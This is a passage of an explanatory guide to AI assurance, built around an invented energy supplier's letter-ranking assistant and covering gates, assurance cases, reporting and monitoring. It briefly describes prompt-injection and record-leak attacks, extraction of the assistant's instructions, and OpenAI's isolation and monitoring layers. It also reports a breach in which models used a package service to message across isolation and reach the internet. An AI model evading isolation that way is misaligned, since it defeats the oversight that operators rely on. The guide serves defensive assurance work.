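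A tick in both columns of a map would hide this difference. *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024) describes NIST's method for recording such relationships in varying degrees of detail. The supplier could simply mark each link in its map "fully" or "partly" and name any missing part.

When two obligations cover different aspects of the same action, Butt and colleagues keep both, which works only if an organisation can meet both at once. If the supplier's complaints policy required it to keep letters for two years and its privacy policy required it to delete them after one, no evidence could satisfy both policies, and the supplier would have to change one of them.

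Criteria that look identical may also set different values. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared four agencies' security rules for data they share with states. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2020) found that between 49% and 79% of the values conflicted, such as the number of failed log-ons allowed before lockout. A system that locks users out after five failed attempts would meet a limit of five but fail a limit of three, even though the same screenshot would prove in both cases that a limit exists.

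Another mismatch is that some criteria apply to an organisation and others to a single system. Dhiman (2026) warns in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* that a control that satisfies ISO/IEC 42001 across a company does not automatically meet the AI Act's requirements for one system's data. The supplier might have an excellent company-wide data policy and still include hardly any letters from households that rely on medical equipment when it tests its assistant. For the same reason, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't establish that a system complies with the Act. Only harmonised standards under the Act can create a legal presumption that it does.

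Dhiman also recommends recording each framework's risk rating separately instead of averaging them. The hardship assistant may fall outside the Act's high-risk class but belongs in the supplier's own high tier. An average of "medium" would misstate the legal duties and understate the danger. Dhiman's scheme is conceptual and has not been tested in the field, but this advice takes little effort to follow.

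### The Carnegie Mellon prototype

Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University designed and tried out a joint process that covers a system from the first idea to monitoring after release. The assessor first identifies the people who fill six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and members of affected communities. One person may fill several roles. A responsibility matrix shows how involved each role should be at each stage, which helps the assessor decide whom to ask about what.

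The assessor then interviews these people and collects artefacts such as data, source code, models and documentation. The assessor uses this evidence to fill in a "maturity matrix", which divides the system's life into five stages with 41 subcategories in total. Each subcategory gets one grade for process, based on the interviews, and one for outcome, based on the artefacts. Each grade is Lagging, Basic, Intermediate or Industry-Leading.

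Grading process and outcome separately would be useful at the energy supplier. For "maintenance and updates", the process might be Intermediate, because the policy specifies who must review each new version and when. The outcome would probably be only Basic, because the supplier completed six of ten reviews. An assessor who relied on interviews alone could miss the difference.

The lowest grade in a stage determines the stage's rating.

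| Lowest grade in the stage | Rating |
|---|---|
| No grade possible, for lack of access | 1: inadequate access |
| Lagging | 2: below baseline expectations |
| Basic | 3: meets the baseline, without evidence of best practice |
| Intermediate or better | 4: meets best practice |

The lowest stage rating then becomes the rating for the whole system, so one Lagging grade out of 82 is enough to bring a system down to a rating of 2. This prevents good documentation from compensating for a dangerous weakness. But a system with one Lagging grade gets the same overall rating as a system with sixty, so readers also need the individual grades.

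Kim and colleagues applied the framework to two real systems. One was a tool for tagging business documents at a large private firm, where they interviewed four employees. The other helped a public agency allocate housing assistance, and they interviewed seven people involved with it. They also interviewed six experts in assurance, auditing or governance.

The interviews revealed problems that a model test would have missed. One interviewee said the firm built the tagging tool partly to show it was doing something with AI, despite little evidence that the project was technically feasible. The intended users had little say at the start, and another interviewee described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". The tool was poorly received in testing and never went into use. At the housing agency, an end-user wanted concrete information about the model's effects on people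 but could not get it. Three successive teams had worked on that system, and some knowledge was lost when people left.

These findings suggest that assessors should start early, before a company spends money on a tool nobody wants and while the people who made the decisions are still there. They are weaker evidence that the framework works as designed, because Kim and colleagues collected no outcome data from either system and so tested only half of the grading. Under a strict application of their own rules, both systems would have received a 1 for inadequate access. Both studies also looked back at existing systems, and the firm had already decommissioned the tagging tool, so nobody could show that following the recommendations improved anything.

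The tagging tool was not a fully independent test either, because Kim and colleagues used interviews about the tool to design the matrix they then applied to it. They interviewed nobody from an affected community. The experts, whom they found largely through their own contacts, mostly thought the framework was sound and usable, but they judged it from a ten-minute presentation without using it. NIST and PwC, an accounting firm that sells assurance, helped fund the research.

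One expert thought the framework too general, and another thought it less suitable for general-purpose AI. Three suggested changes for companies that use other firms' models, such as adding "integrators" as a role and skipping some stages. The energy supplier would need those changes because its assessor can't see how the developer collected the language model's training data. Under the current rules, one subcategory that the assessor can't grade would keep the whole system at 1, however well the supplier ran it.

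Security is another gap. The interview questions cover data breaches, but none of the 41 subcategories is named for security, so an assessor would have to add tests for attacks such as hidden instructions in letters. The matrix also grades each subcategory separately, so the assessor has to work out how a weakness in one affects the evidence for another.

### How findings in one domain affect another

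The supplier's safety assessor ran 300 past letters through a copy of the system, which missed 12 of them. Like the live system, the copy automatically uses the newest version of the language model. Suppose one of the four unreviewed updates took effect during the test, and the new version is still in use. Some letters would have gone to the old version and some to the new one. Nobody could tell which, because the copy recorded each letter and its score but, like the supplier's case log, not the model version.

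If the switch came halfway through, the new version might have missed none of its 150 letters or as many as 12, which would be 8%. At least one of the two versions probably exceeds the board's tolerance of 2%, since two versions within that limit would have only about a 2% chance of missing 12 or more letters between them. But the test doesn't reveal whether the faulty version is the one now ranking customers' letters.

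Either weakness alone would have done less damage. If the log had included the version, the assessor could have separated the results by version. If the supplier had reviewed the update, it could have compared both versions' scores on the same fixed set of letters to see whether the ranking had changed. The supplier now has to fix both weaknesses and pay for the test again.

The missed reviews also depended on two companies, the developer and the supplier. Butt and colleagues suggest splitting such a control into a duty to produce the evidence and a duty to accept it. The developer met the first duty by sending notice of all four updates, but nobody at the supplier was responsible for receiving the notices, so an assessor who examined only the developer would have found nothing wrong.

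Interviews can change what a test result means. The safety test counts a letter as safe if it reaches the top two hundred, but staff told the interviewers that on Mondays they only skim the last fifty of those. Suppose 20 of the 288 letters that passed the test were in that last fifty. If letters arrive evenly through the working week, about four of the 20 would come on a Monday. The number that might not get a proper reading would then rise from the 12 that failed the test to about 16 out of 300.

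A fix in one domain can also create problems in another. The safety assessor proposes using the daily check of low-ranked letters to review those that contain words like "oxygen". A security tester would object that a firm paid to write hardship letters could put the word in every letter and crowd out the genuine ones. The supplier could respond by checking letters from customers with registered medical equipment first.

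### One team or separate specialists

These examples are the best argument for an integrated team. Each problem falls between two domains, so separate specialists could do their work perfectly and still miss it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assess each frontier developer as a whole for a similar reason.

Assessing the four areas separately also duplicates work. State officials told GAO that the agencies' differing requirements took extra time and money and could ultimately detract from security. These officials bore the burden themselves, and the survey concerned ordinary cybersecurity, but the same effect is plausible for AI because engineers who answer the same question in four formats have less time to fix problems.

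Separate specialists can assess each subject in more depth. Someone who can write 200 convincing attacks may not know how to calculate a confidence interval, and a statistician may not recognise a dangerous permission. A mixed team can therefore treat the less familiar subject superficially. For example, a safety assessor might read the 1.5% success rate of the data-leak attack as an ordinary error rate.

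Separate teams are also less likely to all make the same mistake. If any team has a 20% chance of leaving the billing system out of its description of the hardship assistant, a joint team with one description would miss it 20% of the time, while four independent teams would all miss it only 0.16% of the time (0.2^4). The real advantage is smaller because all four teams would read the same misleading documents, but a shared description can still carry one person's error into every test.

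People in a joint team also influence one another. If the lead assessor remarks early that the supplier seems careful, a specialist may hesitate to rate a finding as severe. A lead facing a deadline may be tempted to soften a finding so that the team can agree on the report.

The supplier can get most of both benefits if everyone works from the same scope, evidence and interviews but the specialists make their judgements separately. Someone who didn't write the system description checks it against the running system. Each specialist writes down their findings and provisional ratings before seeing anyone else's. The specialists then meet to look for dependencies, and the lead assessor may change a rating only by recording the reason and any disagreement from the specialist.

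The specialists needn't all work for one firm. Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting or consortia when a single auditing organisation lacks the range of expertise. They also accept audits of particular domains, provided the field as a whole covers everything. A single company can't easily rely on that condition unless somebody has the job of checking it. If the supplier commissions four separate reports, it should pay one person to read them together, with access to the underlying evidence and the authority to ask for a test to be repeated.

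Kim and colleagues tested only their own joint process, so their study can't show whether it finds more than separate specialists would. A fair comparison would give an integrated team and a team of separate specialists the same system, the same budget and the same planted faults, some within one domain and some between domains. The integrated team should do better on the faults between domains. If it also missed many more of the difficult faults within a single domain than the specialists did, the case for integration would be much weaker.

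## From findings to a deployment decision

Once the assessors have agreed on their findings, someone has to decide whether to deploy the system. Organisations often make this decision at a gate, which a system passes only if it meets minimums set in advance. There are three main ways to combine the findings: average the scores, set a minimum for each domain, or write an assurance case that argues from the evidence to a conclusion.

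### Averages and minimums

Suppose an assessor scores a system from 0 to 1 in each domain and gives it 0.8 for governance, 0.7 for transparency, 0.4 for security and 0.6 for safety. The average is 0.625, so the system passes if the average has to reach 0.6, but it fails on security if every domain has to reach 0.5.

An average lets a strength in one domain cancel a weakness in another. That makes sense only if the strength reduces the harm, and good board minutes don't stop an attacker from reading customers' medical details. If the company raised its governance and transparency scores to 1.0, the system would pass even with a security score of zero, because the average would be 0.65. Documents usually cost less to improve than security, so a company has an incentive to improve its documents when it should fix its security. Averages are easy to game, and Brundage and colleagues want audit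 criteria protected against gaming.

Minimums can also cause sound systems to fail by chance. If measurement error gives a sound system a 5% chance of falling below the minimum in each domain, it has a 19% chance of failing at least one of four (1 − 0.95^4 ≈ 0.19). With a minimum for each of the 82 grades in the Carnegie Mellon matrix, nearly every sound system would fail at least one. An organisation should set only a few minimums and retest systems that narrowly miss them.

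Setting a minimum for every safeguard can also be too strict when safeguards back each other up. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI uses four layers of protection for its most capable models: training the model to behave as intended (alignment), isolating it, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring. OpenAI thinks alignment alone can't yet prevent harm during research, so at that stage it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. A strict minimum for alignment would stop the research even if the other layers kept the risk low. For example, if isolation fails in one dangerous attempt in 100, and monitoring misses one in ten of those failures, one attempt in 1,000 gets past both.

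That calculation assumes that the layers fail independently, which they may not. In OpenAI's July 2026 breach, the models used an internal service for software packages both to pass messages between agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another and to reach the internet, so one weak point defeated two separations. It is therefore better to set a minimum for the combined safeguards against each severe harm, and to check what those safeguards have in common.

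### The Risk-Based AI Assurance Framework

Muhammad and Yow (2026), in *Risk-Based AI Assurance Framework*, propose a gate with minimums that depend on risk. They first multiply the likelihood of a harm (*L*) by its impact (*I*) and convert the result into a severity score:

U = 1 − e^(−k·L·I)

The constant *k* controls how sharply the curve bends. They then calculate a Governance Risk Score (GRS), a weighted average of severity and five other ratings:

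GRS = αU + β₁C + β₂G + β₃T + β₄E + β₅R

The ratings cover the sensitivity of the context (*C*), governance obligations (*G*), technical exposure (*T*), the operating environment (*E*) and the risk remaining after controls (*R*). The weights add up to 1, and each organisation can choose its own.

Two indices measure the evidence. The Traceability Adequacy Index (TAI) averages five equally weighted components: data versions, model versions, logs, checkpoints during the system's life, and whether results can be reproduced. The Explainability Adequacy Index (EAI) weights the faithfulness of explanations and the keeping of records of them at 0.20 each, and stability, coverage, usefulness to people and consistency across runs at 0.15 each.

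The gate compares both indices with minimums for the system's risk tier. A "sandbox" is an isolated test environment.

| Tier | GRS | Minimum TAI | Minimum EAI | Both minimums met | Either missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 0.85 or more | 0.80 | 0.75 | Deploy with continuous monitoring and audits | Block |
| High | 0.70–0.84 | 0.70 | 0.70 | Deploy with controls | Block |
| Moderate | 0.50–0.69 | 0.60 | 0.60 | Pilot or controlled rollout | Sandbox |
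| Low | 0.30–0.49 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Limited or internal use | Sandbox |
| Minimal | Below 0.30 | None | None | Research sandbox only | Research sandbox only |

Muhammad and Yow also calculate an Assurance Adequacy Score (AAS) from the risk score and the weaker of the two indices. They use the weaker index so that good traceability can't offset poor explanations, or the reverse. They demonstrate the framework on five simulated cases.

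| Case | GRS | TAI | EAI | AAS | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion detector in a laboratory | 0.62 | 0.714 | 0.735 | 0.665 | Pilot or controlled rollout |
| Same detector in a security operations centre | 0.83 | 0.714 | 0.735 | 0.770 | Deploy with controls |
| Biometric access control, weak evidence | 0.88 | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.48 | Block |
| Biometric access control, strong evidence | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.814 | Deploy with continuous audits |
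| Credit scoring | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.782 | Deploy with controls |

All five adequacy scores are within 0.003 of the square root of the product of the risk score and the weaker index. For the detector in the laboratory, for example, √(0.62 × 0.714) = 0.665.

This formula has a serious flaw. Muhammad and Yow state that, for a fixed level of assurance, higher risk reduces the adequacy score, but their own results show the opposite. The intrusion detector has identical evidence in both settings, yet its score rises from 0.665 to 0.770 in the riskier one. A board that read the score as a measure of readiness would think the detector was more ready in the setting that calls for more care. The gate doesn't use the adequacy score, so an organisation could drop the score without changing any decision.

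The rules for the lowest tier are too strict. When both indices are 0.9, a system with a risk score of 0.8 may be deployed, but one with a score of 0.2 can never leave the research sandbox. A company with a harmless tool for summarising meetings would have to make the tool riskier before it was allowed to use it. Minimal-risk systems should instead be allowed to run after a few basic checks.

The gate avoids averaging the two indices, but each index is itself an average, so essential components need their own minimum scores. A system with no logs and perfect marks on the other four traceability components gets a TAI of 0.80, enough for the critical tier. Similarly, a system whose explanations have nothing to do with how it makes decisions could get an EAI of 0.80.

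The risk score can also place a dangerous system in a low tier. Suppose the invented energy supplier sets *k* at 3 and gives severity a weight of 0.4 and each of the other five ratings a weight of 0.12. It rates its hardship assistant at 0.9, 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.5 on those five. Impact is 1, because a household on medical equipment could lose its power. If the supplier measures the likelihood of a dangerous ranking per letter, the likelihood is close to 0 and the risk score is 0.36, in the low tier. If it measures the likelihood per year, the likelihood is close to 1 and the score is 0.74, in the high tier.

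The severity formula makes it harder to distinguish between high risks, although it is meant to help. With *k* at 3, increasing *L* × *I* from 0.1 to 0.3 adds 0.33 to severity, but increasing it from 0.8 to 1.0 adds only 0.04. The score also counts the risk that remains after controls, so a promised safeguard could lower the tier.

Muhammad and Yow's framework has no index for security or safety. They treat privacy and security as neighbouring fields, recommend other frameworks for them, and suggest adding indices later. If their gate were the only check, the hardship assistant could pass once the supplier had fixed its logs and explanations, even if it still leaked customers' records and ranked 4% of the most urgent letters too low.

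The five simulated cases show how the calculation works, but not whether the systems it blocks would have caused more harm than those it approves. The second biometric system only just reaches the minimum EAI of 0.75, so an assessor who marked one component slightly lower would block its deployment. Muhammad and Yow sensibly recommend varying the weights and treating uncertain inputs as ranges. If the risk score's 90th percentile falls in a higher tier than its median, the cautious choice is to use the higher tier.

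The framework's most useful idea is that the minimum evidence should rise with the risk. OpenAI applies a similar principle in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025. It commits not to deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. At the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

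Such thresholds can change. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after its Astra model came close to the critical threshold for cyber capabilities. There may be good reasons to revise the rules at such a time, and the new ones could be stricter. An assessor should still record which version was in force when the company made a decision, and check whether a later version allows something the earlier one prohibited.

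### Building an assurance case

A score of 0.4 for security doesn't tell a board what is wrong or whether another safeguard makes up for it. An assurance case sets out the reasoning. Engineers often draw it as a tree, with a top claim supported by smaller claims, each backed by evidence. Part of the energy supplier's case might look like this:

- **Top claim:** No household on medical equipment loses power because the assistant ranked its letter too low.
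  - **Argument:** A low ranking leads to this harm only if the billing system then disconnects the household. The top claim therefore holds if low rankings are rare and the billing system stops the disconnections that could follow.
    - **Claim 1:** The assistant misses at most 2% of urgent letters from these households. **Evidence:** It missed 12 of 300, so the claim fails.
    - **Claim 2:** The billing system disconnects nobody with registered medical equipment until staff have reviewed the account. **Evidence:** None yet, because the supplier hasn't built this control.
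    - **Claim 3:** The version of the language model in use is the one the assessor tested. **Evidence:** The test didn't record the version, so nobody can show this.

The tree shows how the claims depend on one another. Without Claim 3, even a perfect ranking test would provide little evidence about the live assistant. If Claim 2 holds, registered households could still be protected even if the ranking were poor.

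The argument connecting evidence to a claim matters as much as the evidence. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published example that uses evidence to directly support the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, without any such argument. If the evidence were that a model failed a set of hacking tasks, the argument would have to explain why the model still couldn't help a skilled attacker who has better tools and more time, and it would have to be written down for readers to challenge it.

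The case should also record any doubts about its claims, the evidence for them, or the arguments that connect the two. Safety engineers often call these doubts "defeaters".

| Doubt | What it weakens | How to resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| A model update may have taken effect during the ranking test | The evidence for Claim 1 | Repeat the test on one fixed version |
| Some households haven't registered their equipment | The argument from Claim 2 to the top claim | Have staff read a customer's letter before any disconnection |
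| Paid letter-writers could push genuine letters below the cut-off | Claim 1 in real use | Add such letters to a full day's post and repeat the test |

Each doubt needs an owner and a deadline, and whoever closes it should name the evidence that resolved it. Any doubts still open on the day of the decision go on the list of residual risks that someone has to accept or reject.

Small doubts about individual claims can add up. If a top claim depends on five independent claims, and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is only 77%. A reader who finds each supporting claim convincing could still be too confident in the top claim.

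### The risk of confirmation bias

A team that must argue its system is safe may look mainly for evidence that it is. Feakins and colleagues discuss an objection by AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they harm people's reasoning. He thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead.

One reply is that an explicit argument is easier to challenge. *Safety cases for frontier AI* describes writing a safety case as a way to stress-test a risk assessment, because developers and outsiders can more easily spot its shortcomings. An outsider reading the supplier's tree, for example, could quickly ask about households that haven't registered their equipment. That gap would be harder to notice in a folder of test results.

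Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt's objection applies mostly to safety cases written just before release. Starting early helps because a team can still change the design in response to what it finds. But a team that has spent two years building a system and writing its safety case along the way may be even more reluctant to conclude that the system is unsafe.

A better protection is to have someone else argue that the system is dangerous. Some AI researchers recommend putting this argument in a "risk case" for reviewers to read alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence have already reviewed and rejected risk cases, and that engineers first proposed them as a replacement for safety cases. That history is a reason for caution, but a written opposing argument might still expose errors. The supplier could test the idea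 cheaply by paying a debt adviser and a security tester to spend a week challenging its safety case.

### Safety cases at OpenAI

OpenAI has begun to apply safety cases to training as well as release. In September 2026, it acknowledged that it would be hard to make safety cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges at each new level of capability. In November, it included safety cases in *Managing frontier AI risk*. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI will stop training or withhold a release if the evidence doesn't meet its standard.

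That commitment matters more than the format of the documents, because without it a safety case is a description that can't stop anything. Its strength depends on how precisely OpenAI defines the standard and who decides whether the evidence meets it. OpenAI's September guidelines partly address who decides. According to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, should review each safety case, and each manager should be able to veto the training run.

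Giving each reviewer a veto catches more errors than a majority vote. If each of three reviewers has an independent 50% chance of noticing a fatal flaw, at least one will notice it 87.5% of the time, but a majority will do so only 50% of the time. The advantage is probably smaller in practice, because the reviewers read the same document and work for the same company. Vetoes also stop more sound projects, which is acceptable when the possible harm is severe.

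The guidelines would also hold the managers of a training run accountable, including in their performance reviews, for its safety case and for the response to any incident. This gives them a reason to care about safety, but it could also discourage them from reporting incidents. Performance reviews should therefore reward managers for reporting problems promptly, even problems they caused. A more clearly useful proposal is to pause training automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time.

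### The decision on the hardship assistant

The energy supplier's gate has one essential requirement in each domain.

| Domain | Requirement | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | The owner reviews every new model version before it goes live | Four of ten updates had no review |
| Transparency | Staff can link every ranking to a model version | They can't for about 5,000 letters a year |
| Security | No letter can expose another customer's record | Three of 200 attacks did |
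| Safety | At most 2% of urgent letters from households on medical equipment fall below the cut-off | 12 of 300 did, or 4% |

The assistant fails all four. The supplier should take it out of service and not relaunch it until it passes.

However, switching off the ranking without other changes could make matters worse. Staff read about 250 of the 500 letters that arrive each day. If they read 250 in order of arrival, half of the urgent letters would have to wait, whereas the assistant ranked only 4% of urgent letters too low.

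The supplier should therefore first protect customers while their letters are unread. On the day it switches off the assistant, it should suspend disconnections for everyone with registered medical equipment and anyone whose hardship letter staff haven't yet read. It should also tell customers that nobody has read their letter yet and give them a phone number for emergencies. Temporary staff can help with the backlog, and a simple search for words like "oxygen" can help staff find some of the most urgent letters sooner.

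Next, the supplier should make its evidence reliable by keeping the model version fixed, recording it next to every score, and assigning someone to read the developer's notices. Without these changes, a new test could be as hard to interpret as the last one, so they should come first even though the engineers may prefer to start with the ranking. The engineers should then improve the ranking and restrict each record lookup to the customer who sent the letter. The assessor can then retest both.

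If the retests go well, the supplier could run a three-month pilot under these conditions:

- Staff read every letter on the day it arrives, and the assistant only suggests the order.
- The assistant can't send messages or look up records.
- The model version stays fixed, and only the assistant's owner can approve a change.
- The suspension of disconnections stays in place.
- Someone on duty has the authority to stop the pilot, and has practised doing so.

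During the pilot, a bad ranking could delay a letter by a few hours, but it couldn't leave the letter unread or lead to a disconnection. Staff would also find out whether the suggested order helps them.

The pilot would give only a rough estimate of the miss rate. About 31 urgent letters from households on medical equipment would arrive in three months, and even if the assistant missed none of them, its true miss rate could still be about 9%. Two misses would be a good reason to stop, because an assistant with a true miss rate of 1% would have only about a 4% chance of missing two or more. But an assistant as bad as the current one would have only about a 35% chance of missing that many, so this rule would usually fail to catch it. Showing a miss rate below 2% from live letters alone would take more than 14 months without a miss.

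The supplier therefore shouldn't move to full service just because the pilot went smoothly. It should also keep the rule that someone reads a customer's letter before any disconnection. Staff would have to read only the unread letters of customers about to lose power, which should take much less time than reading all 500 a day.

### Who accepts the residual risk

Some risk would remain even then, and the person accepting it needs to have it explained plainly. Suppose the supplier returned to full service with a miss rate of 4%, or about five dangerous rankings a year, and three-quarters of the households concerned had registered their equipment. Staff recognised 65% of the urgent letters planted in their daily checks, so they might overlook 35% of real urgent letters when reading them before a disconnection. In the worst case, where all five households were due for disconnection, the rule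 would fail for about 0.4 households a year (5 × 0.25 × 0.35), or roughly one every two years.

The supplier's board should reject that risk, since another safeguard is available at little cost. Staff could phone or visit every customer before disconnecting them and ask about medical equipment. People might never have suggested this if they had seen only a rating of "medium residual risk".

The assessor shouldn't accept the risk on the supplier's behalf, because at the next assessment they would be judging their own decision. The assistant's owner can recommend a relaunch but has an interest in the project's success. For a system in the high tier, a director responsible for customers' welfare should make the decision, and the board should review it. The director needs the authority to refuse and the budget to pay for more staff, since otherwise refusal may not be realistic.

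The households bear most of the risk and have no part in the decision. The director should at least ask a debt advice charity to comment on the case, and record the reasons for rejecting any of its recommendations.

The signed decision should state the system version, the remaining doubts, the conditions and an expiry date. If the director doesn't renew it by then, the assistant should switch off automatically, but the protection against disconnection should stay in force.

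## Reporting results and keeping them current

The director who decides whether the fictional energy supplier's assistant may run depends on the assessor's report, as do the energy regulator and the debt advice charity, because none of them will have watched the tests. They also need to know when to stop relying on the report.

### What the report contains

Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to follow a standard structure that covers scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. A usable report also identifies the version the assessors examined, what they left out, and the date or event that ends its validity. The report on the hardship assistant might contain these entries:

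| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Object and version | The hardship assistant. Language model version unknown, because the test copy used the newest one and kept no record |
| Scope | Ranking, automatic messages, staff checks, disconnections |
| Exclusions | How the developer trained the model; the debt-collection team's use of the same model |
| Criteria | The gate's four requirements, which the board set before the tests |
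| Assurance level | Reasonable for the data leak; limited for the miss rate |
| Access | All the supplier's software, logs and staff; black-box access to the language model |
| Methods | 300 past letters, 200 attacks, 40 planted letters, a year of version logs, separate interviews |
| High-severity findings | Letters can expose other customers' records; 12 of 300 urgent letters missed; four of ten updates unreviewed; about 5,000 letters a year with no certain model version |
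| Low-severity findings | Attackers can extract the assistant's general instructions, which contain no secrets |
| Conclusion | The assistant fails all four requirements and should stay out of service until it passes a retest |
| Assumptions | Nobody altered the logs; future letters resemble past ones |
| Valid until | Any change to the model, instructions, permissions or cut-off, and six months at most |

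The first entry should be compulsory because everyone involved will find it embarrassing and may want to leave it out. Without it, the assessor could report a 4% miss rate and readers would assume the figure described the assistant now in use.

An unfavourable conclusion needs an end date as much as a favourable one. For example, if a supplier has fixed a data leak and passed a retest, a competitor who quotes the old report is misleading people.

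The supplier should see a draft before the report is final. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies a structured opportunity to correct factual errors without letting them influence the conclusions. The supplier can ask for a correction if the draft gives the wrong number of attacks, but the assessor should refuse a request to replace "missed 4%" with "caught 96%", because that would only change the emphasis. A list of every requested change, with the assessor's answer, lets the board see whether the supplier asked for corrections or changes in emphasis.

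### The full report and the public summary

Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the board, the executives and in some cases regulators, and let auditors and companies publish a summarised or redacted version for everyone else. The supplier has good reasons to withhold the hardship letters and the wording of the three letters that extracted other customers' data, but not the number of attacks that worked, the miss rate or the exclusions. A summary omits too much if its readers would think better of the assistant than readers of the full report would.

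Companies and assessors disagree about who should control redactions. Krywko reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier AI companies and giving them the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that a company that reserves the right to redact in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, expects redaction to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

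Chiodo goes too far, since nobody should publish a working attack. Edwards's concern is harder to answer, because almost any embarrassing detail about an AI company is also proprietary. METR partly addressed this in its October assessment of Anthropic by keeping the right to disclose whether its findings depended significantly on redacted information, and by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can then see which conclusions they have to take on trust, though a company can still redact for commercial reasons.

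### How a narrow finding becomes an endorsement

Suppose the supplier fixes the data leak and the assessor writes: "In June, the lookup restriction blocked all 500 requests for other customers' records that we made through the assistant's account." In the public summary, this becomes "testers could not obtain other customers' data". The press office then writes "independent experts find AI assistant secure", and a year later the supplier describes its AI on its website as "independently assured". Each person can drop a detail that seems minor, without lying, and the last version still ends up covering systems that the assessor never saw.

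Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that customers may mistake limited findings for a broader endorsement when major risks fall outside an assessment's scope. The warning is sound, although Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance and benefits if buyers become more demanding.

People quote a report's conclusion without the exclusions listed many pages later, so the assessor should put the most important limit in the same sentence as the finding: "The restriction on record lookups worked in June; we did not test the web form's identity check." The contract can also require the supplier to get the assessor's approval before quoting the report in advertising.

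### Following up the findings

A finding can stay open for years if the report only recommends that "the supplier" fix it. Each finding needs a named owner, a deadline and an agreed test for closing it.

| Finding | Owner | Deadline | What closes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters can expose other customers' records | Head of engineering | Lookups off the same day; permanent fix in 30 days | The software rejects every direct request for another customer's record, and ordinary letters still get through |
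| 12 of 300 urgent letters missed | The assistant's owner | Before any relaunch | A retest on one fixed version, with letters the engineers haven't seen |
| Four updates unreviewed | The assistant's owner | Two weeks | A tester tries to load an unapproved version and fails |
| No model version in the case log | Data manager | Two weeks | The assessor traces 50 new letters, some from the day of an update |
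| General instructions can be extracted | Customer service director, who accepts the risk | Review in six months | Stays open as an accepted risk |

A finding's owner may report that a fix is ready, but someone else should retest it and close the finding. If the owner needs more time, a more senior person should approve the new date and record why. Otherwise, repeated 30-day extensions can leave customers' data exposed for a year without anyone having decided to allow it.

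Boards often receive a single figure, such as "80% of findings closed". The supplier could reach 80% here by closing everything except the data leak. A list of open findings by severity and age is more useful.

An accepted risk needs its own record of who accepted it, why, on what conditions and until when. For example, someone might accept the risk that attackers can extract an assistant's instructions. If an engineer later pastes an access key into those instructions, the weakness becomes severe, and the person who accepted the risk needs to be told.

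### Periodic, triggered and continuous checks

Brundage and colleagues match how often things are rechecked to how fast they change. They combine periodic in-depth assessments of things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture; reviews triggered by events such as new releases or serious incidents; and continuous automated monitoring of things that can change at any moment, such as a model's behaviour or configuration.

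The supplier could review its governance policies once a year. Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* sets a minimum of one review a year, with another after any significant change, and includes a check by auditors on whether reviews led to updates. This check matters because a policy signed off five years in a row without edits may be excellent or may not have been read.

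A yearly review would miss most of what could go wrong with the ranking, so the supplier needs to list in advance the events that trigger a recheck. Otherwise, a busy team could argue that a change doesn't count.

| Trigger | What to recheck | When |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier wants a new model version, or the developer plans to retire the current one | Ranking test and attacks | Before the switch |
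| Someone changes the instructions, cut-off, tools or permissions | Everything the change could affect | Before it goes live |
| A household on medical equipment loses power, or staff prevent it at the last moment | Every step from the letter to the disconnection | Starting the same day |
| A message contains another customer's details | Record lookups and the identity check | Messages off at once, then test |
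| More than 600 letters a day for a week | Ranking test with a full day's post of that size | Within a week |
| Researchers publish a new attack on similar assistants | Attack tests | Within two weeks |

The list includes the letter count because a letter's rank depends on the other letters that arrive that day, even when the model version stays the same.

### A monitoring threshold

Once the assistant is back in full service, the supplier should also watch its miss rate. Real letters from households on medical equipment come too slowly for this. Even if the miss rate jumped to 10%, the supplier would expect only about three misses in three months and might not notice them.

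A better method is to mix 100 newly invented urgent letters with the day's real post once a week and run them all through a copy of the system. The letters should be new because an unchanged assistant would tend to repeat its mistakes on old ones. The supplier could set the alarm at six misses out of 100. The table gives the chance of an alarm in any one week.

| True miss rate | Chance of an alarm each week |
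|---|---|
| 2% (the board's tolerance) | 1.5% |
| 4% | 21% |
| 10% | 94% |

An assistant exactly at the tolerance would cause a false alarm less than once a year. A sudden failure would almost certainly show up within a week, but a drift from 2% to 4% would take nearly five weeks to detect on average. Lowering the alarm threshold to four misses would catch the drift sooner but would also cause a false alarm roughly every seven weeks, and staff who get that many may start to ignore them.

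The supplier should decide beforehand what happens when the alarm goes off. The assistant's owner could stop the automatic messages that day, have staff read letters from customers with registered medical equipment before other letters, and call in the assessor.

### How quickly conclusions about capability age

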